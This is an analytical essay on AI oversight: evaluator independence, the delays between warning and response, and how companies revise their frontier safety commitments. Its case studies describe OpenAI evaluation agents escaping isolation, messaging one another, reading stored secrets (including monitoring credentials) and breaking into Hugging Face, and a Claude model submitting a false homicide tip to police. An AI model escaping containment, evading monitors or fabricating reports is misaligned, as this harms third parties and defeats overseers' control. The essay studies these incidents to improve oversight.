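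In-house expertise reduces an agency's dependence on the companies for information. With its own engineers, the agency in the invented example could build hospital and power-plant networks and run the test itself. But it matters who pays the experts. Companies have funded some technical positions in Congress, and a staffer told Wei and colleagues that more technical expertise sometimes makes offices less likely to choose the strictest rules. That could mean experts prevent bad laws, or that they bring the industry's outlook with them. But a contributor to Semafor's *Debatable* argued that keeping the industry away entirely would produce ignorant policy instead of independent policy.

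Pooled funding has the best evidence behind it, because it was part of the Gujarat package. If developers had combined sales of $100 billion, a 0.05% levy on those sales would raise $50 million a year, five times CAISI's budget. An independent body could use the money to pay evaluators, and could assign them to developers. Because qualified evaluators are scarce and a specialist in biological weapons may be useless for a test of hacking, the body could choose at random within each specialty. It could also have a second team repeat some of the tests. Developers would no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly, but whoever ran the pool would have considerable power over both developers and evaluators.

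Purpose limits and sunset clauses protect companies from government abuse. Under Mehta's plan, the law would punish officials who used safety reports for other purposes, and the reports would leave out model weights and user data. Companies could challenge major decisions in court, and the coordinator's powers would expire unless the legislature renewed them. But sunset clauses also increase the danger of capture, because an agency that needs a new vote every few years has a reason not to anger an industry with $100 million to spend on elections.

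*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that the government set required outcomes and license private regulators. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to invent better methods of oversight, and the government would audit their results. (Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate.) *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which developers that accept oversight by an authorized private body would gain protection from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. If that body were too lenient, victims of misuse would also have lost a way to hold the developer responsible.

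Both plans resemble the old system in Gujarat, where the state certified private auditors and the plants chose among them. Competition drove the price of an audit below the cost of doing it properly. Hadfield and Clark rely on government audits to prevent this, and the trial suggests that such audits can work if inspectors repeat the measurements. *Both eyes open* (2023), which models regulatory markets, finds that some incentives fail to attract good private regulators, and that incentives that set regulators against companies can damage the market.

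The government could license private regulators but assign them to developers itself, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient regulator. But a regulator that can't win clients by doing better work has less reason to invent better tests, and the prospect of better tests was the main argument for having a market.

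## Delay between warning and action

An evaluator can be independent and its warning correct, and the response can still come too late. The delay between a danger and the response to it has five stages. Detection lasts from the first dangerous event until a person or a monitor picks up a signal. Recognition lasts until somebody understands that the signal may mean danger, and escalation until the warning reaches someone with the authority to act. That person then needs time for a decision, and execution lasts until the dangerous activity has actually stopped. A warning is useful only if

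detection + recognition + escalation + decision + execution < time left before harm.

Suppose the hypothetical developer, whose model broke into twenty-three simulated networks, plans to release the model 21 days after the test. The testers need 3 days to analyze the results and 2 to agree that they amount to a warning. Getting a meeting with the executives takes 6 days, they deliberate for 12, and engineers need 2 more to halt the release. That makes 25 days, by which time the model is public. Better software that cut the analysis from 3 days to 1 would still leave a total of 23. If the executives instead decided in 7 days, the total would fall to 20, and the halt would come a day before the planned release.

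### Ten weeks at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. The technical report OpenAI published in August shows that some of its staff had seen parts of the problem as early as May.

| Date | Event | Time to next event | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Agents that should be isolated start leaving one another messages | 14 days | Detection |
| About May 26 | An internal team sees the messages and forbidden internet access | 32 days | Recognition or escalation |
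| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 7 days | Decision |
| July 4 | An internal software service that the agents have taken over fails | 1 day | Detection |
| July 5 | After a second alert, responders take the service offline and begin repairs | 2 days | Escalation |
| July 7 | The hacking evaluations restart | 4 days | Detection |
| July 11 | The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 5 days | Detection |
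| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | 3 days | Detection |
| July 19 | After a third alert, responders stop the evaluations | 1 day | Recognition |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds its own role and tells Hugging Face | 1 day | Execution |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public | | |

The agents left their first message 60 days before the break-in. Someone at OpenAI had seen part of the danger 46 days before it, so slow detection accounts for less than a quarter of the time the company lost.

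The 32 days after the first observation are hard to assign to one stage because OpenAI's report does not describe what the internal team did with what it saw. The team may not have recognized the danger, or it may have told people who did nothing. On July 5 and 6, about 41 days after the first observation, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the messages or grasp what they meant.

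Responders understood the alert much better on June 27. They traced it to the right evaluation and saw that its agents were using the internal service both to exchange messages and to move through the network. They still advised, 14 days before the break-in, that the run did not need to stop. A faster monitor would not have helped, because the people on duty had the facts and made the wrong decision.

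It is less certain that a stop on June 27 would have prevented the attack. OpenAI did stop on July 5, repaired the flaws it knew about, and restarted the evaluations two days later. Agents had internet access again within about a day, through a flaw that nobody had found. A pause in June might have ended the same way, unless somebody had used it to investigate why isolated agents kept reaching one another. But the model that led the attack was still in training while the messages and the internet access were available, and OpenAI found that it had learned some of its bad habits during that training. An investigation in late May could therefore have changed the model as well as the test.

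The third alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later. During that time, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's cloud systems. As Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* pointed out, these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the delay also put later detection at risk.

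Carrying out the shutdown also took days. OpenAI blocked new runs of the evaluation by July 20, and staff reported on July 23 that they had shut down every workload using that family of models. But on July 29 they found one more copy still running.

OpenAI was also slow to recognize a warning from outside. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face described a swarm of AI agents working from many short-lived sandboxes, apparently built on software for security research. In hindsight, this description fits OpenAI's own evaluation, and OpenAI had dealt with a takeover by its own agents less than two weeks earlier. But it contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, faults the monitoring, which never alerted the researchers running the evaluation.

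Almost all of this account comes from OpenAI. The outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the company handled the incident, so nobody independent has checked why the staff on call decided as they did.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, while OpenAI's agents were still at large in its systems, a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about a homicide and described no suspect, but the model filled in the tip form and claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

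On September 28, Anthropic found the false homicide tip that an AI model had submitted to Philadelphia police 72 days earlier. It told the police nine days later, on October 7, so detection accounted for almost 90% of the 81-day delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reported that, after finding the tip, Anthropic ended the automated test and added a further check for future tests. The police called the delay unacceptable.

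Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reported that police found the tip in their records only after Anthropic called them. The website had marked it as spam, so no detective saw it. Officials have not explained why, and it would be unwise to count on the same luck again. A detective who believed the tip could have been questioning the wrong people within days, and a warning that took 81 days would have come too late to prevent that.

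The tip was hard to detect because the model broke no explicit rule. Its instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data but allowed it to submit forms, so a monitor that looked for forbidden actions would have had nothing to report.

Anthropic's earlier response was also too narrow. On July 23, five days after the tip, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its hacking evaluations and found that Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. But the test that produced the tip was not a cyber evaluation, and it apparently stayed in use until late September. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic rates the real-world impact of the tip and similar cases as minimal in *Investigating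 unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

The earliest break-in that the July review uncovered dated from April, so it had gone undetected for at least 84 days. OpenAI's public statement led to the review. Anthropic started looking two days after the statement and went through more than 141,000 evaluation runs, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported.

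It is still unclear whether anybody had noticed those break-ins earlier. A letter to Anthropic on the website of the Office of Rep. Casar asks whether staff at Anthropic or its testing partner saw anything odd before July 23, and who was responsible for reading the network logs. According to the letter, Anthropic had already left the question unanswered once. If nobody saw anything, Anthropic needs better monitors, but if somebody did, it has the same problem as OpenAI.

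### Why people who receive a warning still wait

Diplomats knew about this problem long before AI developers did. *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (Alexander George and Jane Holl, 1997) argued that governments often fail to respond to a coming conflict even when they have been warned of it. A leader who accepts a warning has to decide how to respond, and the options may be expensive, unpopular or at odds with existing policy. Doubting the warning postpones that decision. The evidence is usually weakest early on, when action would be easiest, so early warnings are also the easiest to doubt. Better detection may therefore lead to a longer argument rather than earlier action.

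At OpenAI, it was unclear who had the authority to stop work. The on-call staff "advised" on June 27 that the run could continue, and OpenAI's report doesn't name anyone who made the decision. The company now plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that these powers were vague before. It also says that misbehaving agents don't fit neatly into its usual safety and security categories, so each team could reasonably have thought the problem was another team's responsibility. All three alerts came on a weekend. That may be a coincidence, but junior on-call staff are least likely to wake somebody senior over a doubtful signal on a weekend.

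Stopping an evaluation also has immediate, visible drawbacks, while the danger is uncertain. Suppose a needless stop costs the company $100,000 and a break-in would cost it $10 million. Under the threshold rule for false alarms, the company should stop the evaluation if the probability of a break-in is above about 1%. But the engineer on call has different incentives. A needless stop would anger colleagues, while the blame for a break-in would be spread over many people. If the engineer minds a missed break-in only three times as much as a needless stop, the engineer's cutoff is 25%. The engineer would therefore let the evaluation run at a 10% chance of a break-in, even though the company would want it stopped.

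Some people wait because they want a complete investigation first, which is the reason OpenAI gave for notifying Australia late. But stopping an activity requires much less evidence than explaining it. On July 19, OpenAI's responders shut down the evaluation without knowing it was connected to Hugging Face, and they found the connection the next day. If they had waited to understand the alert, the agents would have kept running for another night.

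People also respond late because they gradually get used to anomalies. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any such damage, but each time engineers analyzed it, concluded that the seals still had a margin of safety, and treated that amount of damage as acceptable from then on. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, but their advice contradicted years of their own organization's reassurances, and their managers overruled them.

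OpenAI's sequence looks similar. Staff saw agents exchange messages in May and again in June, and let the work continue both times. A hacking test makes this worse because the agents are supposed to break into things, so an alert about a break-in can look like proof that the test is working. The comparison is limited, however, because NASA's engineers discussed the seals in formal reviews over several years, whereas OpenAI's two observations were only a month apart and different people may have made them. If the June responders had never heard of the May observation, they lacked the history that would have made the alert alarming, and growing used to warnings would not explain why they let the work continue.

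### Would a small disaster prompt action?

Many people who expect governments and companies to ignore early warnings hope that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would persuade them to act. A disaster makes an abstract danger visible, and voters, officials and company boards may then accept burdens they had refused. Aviation offers some support for this idea, since American pilots got their confidential reporting system after the 1974 crash near Washington.

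The argument assumes that people will recognize that AI caused the disaster, and that it will be bad enough to make them act while leaving time to respond. Those who respond also need power over every competitor, or the careful ones will only fall behind. Finally, they have to draw the right lesson. After Challenger, NASA grounded its shuttles for 32 months and redesigned the seals, but it largely kept its habit of accepting known anomalies. In 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after managers had grown used to pieces of insulating foam striking the craft during launch.

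*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which first appeared in December 2025, makes the case that a warning shot would not slow a race. In its model, two rivals compete to deploy a very powerful AI system. V is the value of winning, I is the cost of deploying, π is the probability that the system is safe, and D is the damage that each rival suffers if it isn't. When the loser gets nothing, the expected results are:

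Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The damage term is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and going first is better whenever πV > I. For example, if V is 30, I is 10 and π is 0.8, then πV is 24, which is greater than I, so going first is better.

| | Damage of 100 | Damage of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −6 | −186 |
| Let the rival deploy first | −20 | −200 |
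| Advantage of going first | 14 | 14 |

Even the company that deploys first expects a net loss, and both would be better off if neither deployed. But each does better by going first than by letting its rival go first, and this advantage would still be 14 if a disaster convinced them that the damage would be ten times as great. The advantage can even grow with the damage. If a company believes that its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 60%, the same increase in damage raises the advantage from 34 to 214.

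The model assumes that the race has already begun and that if one company waits, its rival will deploy. It also assumes that neither company minds risk for its own sake, that the damage hits both equally, and that second place is worth almost nothing. The result depends on these assumptions. In the example, neither company would want to go first if the loser still got 30% of the prize, or if a company that deployed an unsafe system paid a penalty of more than 70 that its rival escaped. The paper also discusses work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who studied rivals that had not yet started to race and found that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

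A disaster can still change the companies' decisions by lowering their estimates of the probability that their systems are safe, even though the size of the damage doesn't affect the calculation. If the disaster persuaded both companies that this probability was 30%, πV would be 9, which is less than the cost of deploying, and both would wait. If the prize were 300, the probability would have to fall below about 3% before they waited. The model's pessimistic conclusion is most convincing if the companies think the prize is enormous, and some of them do talk that way.

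Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the break-in at Hugging Face a warning shot, and companies did respond to it. OpenAI paused some model work, delayed its next model, Astra, and held back its largest planned training run. Anthropic searched its own records, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Most of the new American commitments are voluntary, though. The pauses don't refute the model, which is about the final decision to deploy a system that could decide the whole race. Nobody was hurt, so the break-in is only weak evidence of how companies and governments would respond to a disaster.

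A run of mild incidents could also have the opposite effect. By October 2026 the public had heard about break-ins by models from several companies, and each account included an assurance that little harm had resulted. If the next ten incidents are also harmless, officials may come to accept escaped agents, much as NASA came to accept damaged seals.

### Ways to shorten the delay

The simplest remedy is to name people who can stop work without asking permission. Under OpenAI's new rules, the responders who receive a severe alert may end the experiment themselves, at any hour. That removes most of the escalation stage. It might not have changed the decision of June 27, when the responders seem to have thought no stop was needed. The power to stop work is also of little use if people give in to pressure. The maker of Challenger's boosters could have refused to approve the launch, but its managers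 gave way when NASA objected to a delay. A company that wants people to use this power has to protect them when a stop turns out to be unnecessary.

A default pause requires staff to justify continuing work after an alert, rather than stopping it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity. If the teams on call can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On July 19 this rule would have called for a pause by about 13:03 UTC, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents began reading the stored secrets. The pause still depends on a person, but OpenAI is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

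The weak point of the new rule is what counts as a false alert. The responders on June 27 correctly identified which evaluation had caused the alert and what its agents were doing. A tired engineer could apply the new rule to the same facts and dismiss the alert as false, because hacking is expected in a hacking test. The rule would work better if a pause ended only when somebody had shown that the activity was understood and permitted. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so they were not permitted to exchange messages for any reason.

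OpenAI says that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, which would leave enough time even for a decision as slow as the one on July 19. But OpenAI designed these monitors after studying this incident, and its report gives no false-alarm rate for them. If a monitor also paged the team for fifty harmless events a week, people would soon get used to explaining its alerts away quickly.

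Needless pauses are expensive as well as tiresome. Suppose a developer gets 200 severe alerts a year, of which 4 are real, and each alert pauses work worth $20,000 an hour for three hours. The 196 needless pauses cost about $11.8 million, so the rule pays for itself if each real alert prevents a loss of about $2.9 million. If the pauses interrupted a training run worth ten times as much per hour, each real alert would have to prevent a loss of about $29 million. Managers would then start asking for less sensitive monitors.

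Stopping one task instead of a whole evaluation helps reduce the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when models try to break out of a test or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Decision and execution then take almost no time, and a false alarm ends only one task, so the company can set a much lower threshold. However, the classifier can stop only what it was trained to detect. It probably would not have flagged the Philadelphia tip, because that model had permission to use the web.

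Early partial reports let others act sooner. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after the intrusion ended, while it was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. It did not know which model had attacked it, but it could still tell users to replace their access tokens. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about credentials it had found in its own agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and could confirm the match that day. An early report can also send people after the wrong culprit. The sender can reduce that risk by separating what it has confirmed from what it suspects, and by promising a date for the next update.

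Response plans save time on questions that people can settle in advance. Hugging Face lost time when commercial AI models refused to analyze its attack logs, and it now advises others to choose and test a model for such analysis before they need it. After an attack that ran over a weekend, it also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI is writing a scale that ties each kind of misbehavior to a required response, and is building tools to halt every evaluation of a given type across the company. It needs these tools because staff can't switch off a model quickly if they don't know everywhere it is running, as the straggler of July 29 showed.

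A plan also has to specify when work may resume. OpenAI's restart on July 7 did more damage than any slow alert that month, because the company had repaired known flaws without establishing why the agents kept looking for new ones. It now reviews each workload separately before restarting it, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk hacking tests. If the people who approve a restart are also waiting for the evaluation results, they will feel the same pressure as the engineer on call, with more at stake.

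## Commitments that give way at the threshold

Companies write their own frontier safety frameworks, and they have the strongest reason to revise one when a model reaches a threshold. Executives who want to keep a dangerous model on schedule can change the company's rules, while an engineer who wants to keep a suspicious evaluation running has to get around them.

### Why the promise weakens when it counts

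Suppose the hypothetical developer promised two years ago to hold back any model that broke into twenty simulated networks until better safeguards were ready. Such a delay would cost $120 million, and the company at the time put the chance of ever facing one at 10%, so the promise had an expected cost of $12 million. The promise was worth making because it brought goodwill from recruits, customers and lawmakers worth perhaps $30 million.

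Then a model breaks into twenty-three networks. The delay is now certain to cost the company $120 million, and the company has already gained most of the goodwill from its promise. It will still keep the promise if openly breaking it would cost $200 million in lost trust. But if it can rewrite the rule and lose only $40 million in trust, rewriting is cheapest. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that the best plan in advance is no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out.

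Competition makes the problem worse. While a company pauses, a rival that continues takes its customers. The rival's model may also create the same danger, so the company can argue that pausing would protect nobody.

Companies may also avoid precise promises in the first place. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that they resist written triggers because vague triggers preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors.

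Some revisions are justified, though. Anthropic's first policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. In October 2024 the company concluded that the specified level of this ability did not call for its stricter safeguards, and made the threshold a trigger for further testing instead. If that judgment was right, keeping the old rule would have wasted effort on a false alarm.

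Outsiders can't read executives' motives, but they can check a few signs.

| What to check | Suggests new evidence | Suggests relief from a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | No model is near the threshold | A model is about to cross it |
| Reason | A result that outsiders can examine | The company's own account of what it intended |
| Scope | The change starts with a later model | The change covers the model now in testing |
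| Direction | Similar evidence has also led to stricter rules | Nearly every change makes compliance easier |
| Replacement | Another protection covers the same danger | Nothing of similar strength replaces the rule |

Timing alone is weak evidence, because people study a threshold most closely when a model approaches it and are therefore most likely to find real mistakes in it then.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

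Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The policy's own wording, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was slightly softer: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

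| Date | Main change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 (2.0) | A written argument that a model is far from the thresholds replaces tests fixed in advance | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious |
| May 2025 (2.2) | The stricter security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Misuse is likelier through a jailbreak than through theft of the model |
| February 2026 (3.0) | The company no longer promises to meet its full safety standard regardless of what rivals do | A pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful in the lead |
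| July 2026 (3.4) | Faster AI research counts as crossing the threshold only if overall progress also accelerates | The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement |

Anthropic's 2024 revision followed some small lapses, which the company disclosed itself. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the interval to six months. In one field, its tests had not been designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required, and the new version dropped the fixed buffer. Anthropic argued that rushing tests made them worse, which is plausible, but both changes also made the policy easier to follow.

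The May 2025 change came eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under the stricter standard. By the signs above, the change looks more like relief from a burden. Outsiders can assess the argument about theft, but Anthropic could have made it a year earlier, when no release depended on it.

Version 3.0 made a much larger change. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations on its own. It also acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which careful developers stop and careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

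Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required the company to show how it had dealt with the danger of a model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic had already agreed to publish reports on that danger for its newest models without waiting for the threshold, so it was not simply escaping this duty, though the timing is suspicious.

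Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. In his view, people had wrongly come to think that Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the Responsible Scaling Policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken, and that some now saw every developer's safety promises as worthless.

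Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy, and it announced and explained the change. But if employees, customers and lawmakers spent two years making decisions based on a promise, a clause allowing revision doesn't undo those decisions. The revised policy added regular public risk reports, some with outside review, which let people see a danger but don't require the company to stop.

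Version 3.0 still contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the danger is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the first condition will seldom hold for long.

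Whether a model is "highly capable" also depends on a threshold that Anthropic revised in April and again in July 2026, and that it admitted "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, AI tools that make research far faster than it would otherwise be do not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The estimate covers only some kinds of task, but the revised threshold is supposed to detect this kind of acceleration.

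### A pause that no rule required

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive defended the February change by saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic nevertheless slowed down alone nine months later. On November 30, Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

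Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a LessWrong post, had described a hypothetical pause that would cost the company perhaps $2 billion in value a day and push it towards the cheapest available fix. The rise suggests that investors don't always punish a short delay, and that companies may overestimate what restraint would cost them. But one day's trading doesn't refute the post's scenario, especially since rumors of a codebreaking breakthrough were also circulating.

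The episode supports Anthropic's claim that it can still pause without a binding rule. It also shows the limit of a voluntary pause, because nobody outside the company could have predicted this one or can insist that it continue. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asks for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. One proposal is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself. The difference between the two periods is a fair measure of how much longer a company will wait if its rivals must wait too.

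### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its framework that it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model in its "critical" category if a rival had already released a similar one.

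The argument for the clause is that withholding a capability protects people much less once anyone can get it elsewhere. A public announcement is also better than quietly lowering the standard. However, a second unsafe model gives attackers another system to try, and the first company may fix or withdraw its own. If every developer adopts the same clause, each needs to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one. Mengesha praises the openness of a similar provision in Anthropic's earlier policy but notes that it can only relax a commitment.

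The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026, OpenAI called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, it announced a rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But on September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the existing framework when it named Astra the first OpenAI model to reach the critical threshold for hacking. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

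Rewriting safety rules just as a threshold is crossed would normally be a bad sign. But *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also taking on new burdens, including monitoring that requires about 20% more computing power. On September 28, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The new text of the rules will show whether these burdens become requirements.

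### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A company can also keep the wording of a commitment but change how it interprets it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Its framework required such models to have safeguards against deception, sabotage of safety research and hidden abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released the model without them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so releasing the model without the safeguards could have violated the law.

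OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report published with the model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the company had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment.

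The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Even if OpenAI had always intended its reading, it published the clarification with the model that benefited from it, and outsiders could not check what it had intended.

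The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the complaint seems to have followed. The case also exposed a weakness in SB 53, which lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If OpenAI had added the words about autonomy before releasing the model, it could have kept the same safeguards and left the Midas Project with much less basis for its complaint.

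### When bank supervisors had to act

American bank supervisors faced a similar temptation in the 1980s. They let many insolvent savings institutions stay open, hoping the institutions would recover, and the losses grew. In 1991 Congress introduced "prompt corrective action", which requires supervisors to respond as a bank's capital falls. A bank that drops below the minimum must submit a plan to rebuild its capital and must limit its growth. If its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets, supervisors generally have 90 days to close it or take it over.

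The Government Accountability Office reviewed the system in 2011, after more than 300 banks had failed in the financial crisis. Every bank that went through the process because of falling capital and then failed still caused a loss to the deposit insurance fund. As a share of the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had not gone through the process.

The office's main explanation was that capital is a lagging sign. For example, a bank might have $10 million in capital and $100 million in loans, a large share of them to house builders. When the housing market falls, the bank's reported capital stays at $10 million until it writes down the bad loans. It may then lose $8 million within a few months and go from healthy to nearly insolvent before any milder step has time to work. The review recommended that regulators consider other triggers and found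 that signs such as a concentration of loans in one sector could give earlier warning.

The figures for failed banks leave out any bank the system saved. Supervisors told the office that the system had encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. The result is therefore weak evidence against automatic triggers in general, but good evidence against tying them to a lagging measure. A trigger based on AI incidents would have the same fault, since the first serious incident may be the harm the system was meant to prevent.

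### When bank regulators could choose

Countercyclical buffers leave more to regulators' judgment. Under the Basel III rules, regulators can make banks hold extra capital in a credit boom, usually up to 2.5% of their risk-weighted assets, and let them draw on it in a downturn. The official guide is based on the gap between the ratio of credit to GDP and its long-run trend. The suggested buffer is zero until the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend, then rises linearly to 2.5% at 10 points above. Regulators must consider the guide but may depart from it.

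Several regulators acted too late to have a buffer in place when they needed one. Germany announced its first increase, of 0.25%, in 2019, to take effect in July 2020, but the regulator withdrew it before it took effect because of the pandemic. Most euro-area countries had no buffer of their own in force at that point. The Bank of England announced a 0.5% buffer in March 2016 and cancelled it in July, after the Brexit vote and well before it was due to apply. Banks normally get up to a year's notice of an increase, so any hesitation by the regulator adds to that delay. The US Federal Reserve has never set its buffer above zero.

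Hesitation explains only part of this. In many countries credit was still recovering from the previous crisis and the guide suggested no buffer, so an automatic rule would also have set the buffer at zero. But Rochelle Edge and Nellie Liang found in a 2020 study that countries were more likely to use the buffer if their financial stability committees had stronger powers and fewer member agencies.

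Some regulators have since changed the default. The Bank of England now aims for a capital buffer of about 2% in normal times, so that it doesn't have to recognize a boom before it acts. An AI regulator could likewise require substantial safeguards of every frontier developer in ordinary times and make developers argue for any loosening.

### Mehta's hybrid and the rush to the threshold

Mehta combines the two approaches. Recent averages set the base requirements, and crossing a declared danger threshold tightens them immediately. The coordinator must respond publicly to the index of industry-wide progress but still makes the final decision, as bank regulators do with the credit guide.

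In the invented case, the developer's average might require an outside audit every quarter. The result of twenty-three break-ins would trigger the model's isolation from the network that day, although the average might take two more quarters to reflect it. Acting on the test result addresses the lag that weakened prompt corrective action, because a capability test can reveal a danger before it harms anyone.

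The hybrid doesn't settle who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. The disputes over Anthropic's research threshold and GPT-5.3-Codex were both about whether a rule applied. If the company makes that decision itself, even an automatic response is still largely at its discretion.

Mehta also warns of procyclical incentives, where developers may race to cross a milestone, or conceal their progress, before stricter rules apply. Suppose a rule requires a three-month review of powerful new models from July 1, and a developer plans to release one in August that will earn $100 million a month. If it skips two months of testing and releases the model in June, it gains $300 million in sales by avoiding the review and another $200 million by releasing two months earlier, so the rule gives it a $500 million incentive to test less.

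The EU's two-year grace period for models already on the market by August 2, 2025 created a mild version of this incentive to rush a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after that date, so it evidently didn't think the extra time was worth rushing for. A rule that required a long pause would create a stronger incentive.

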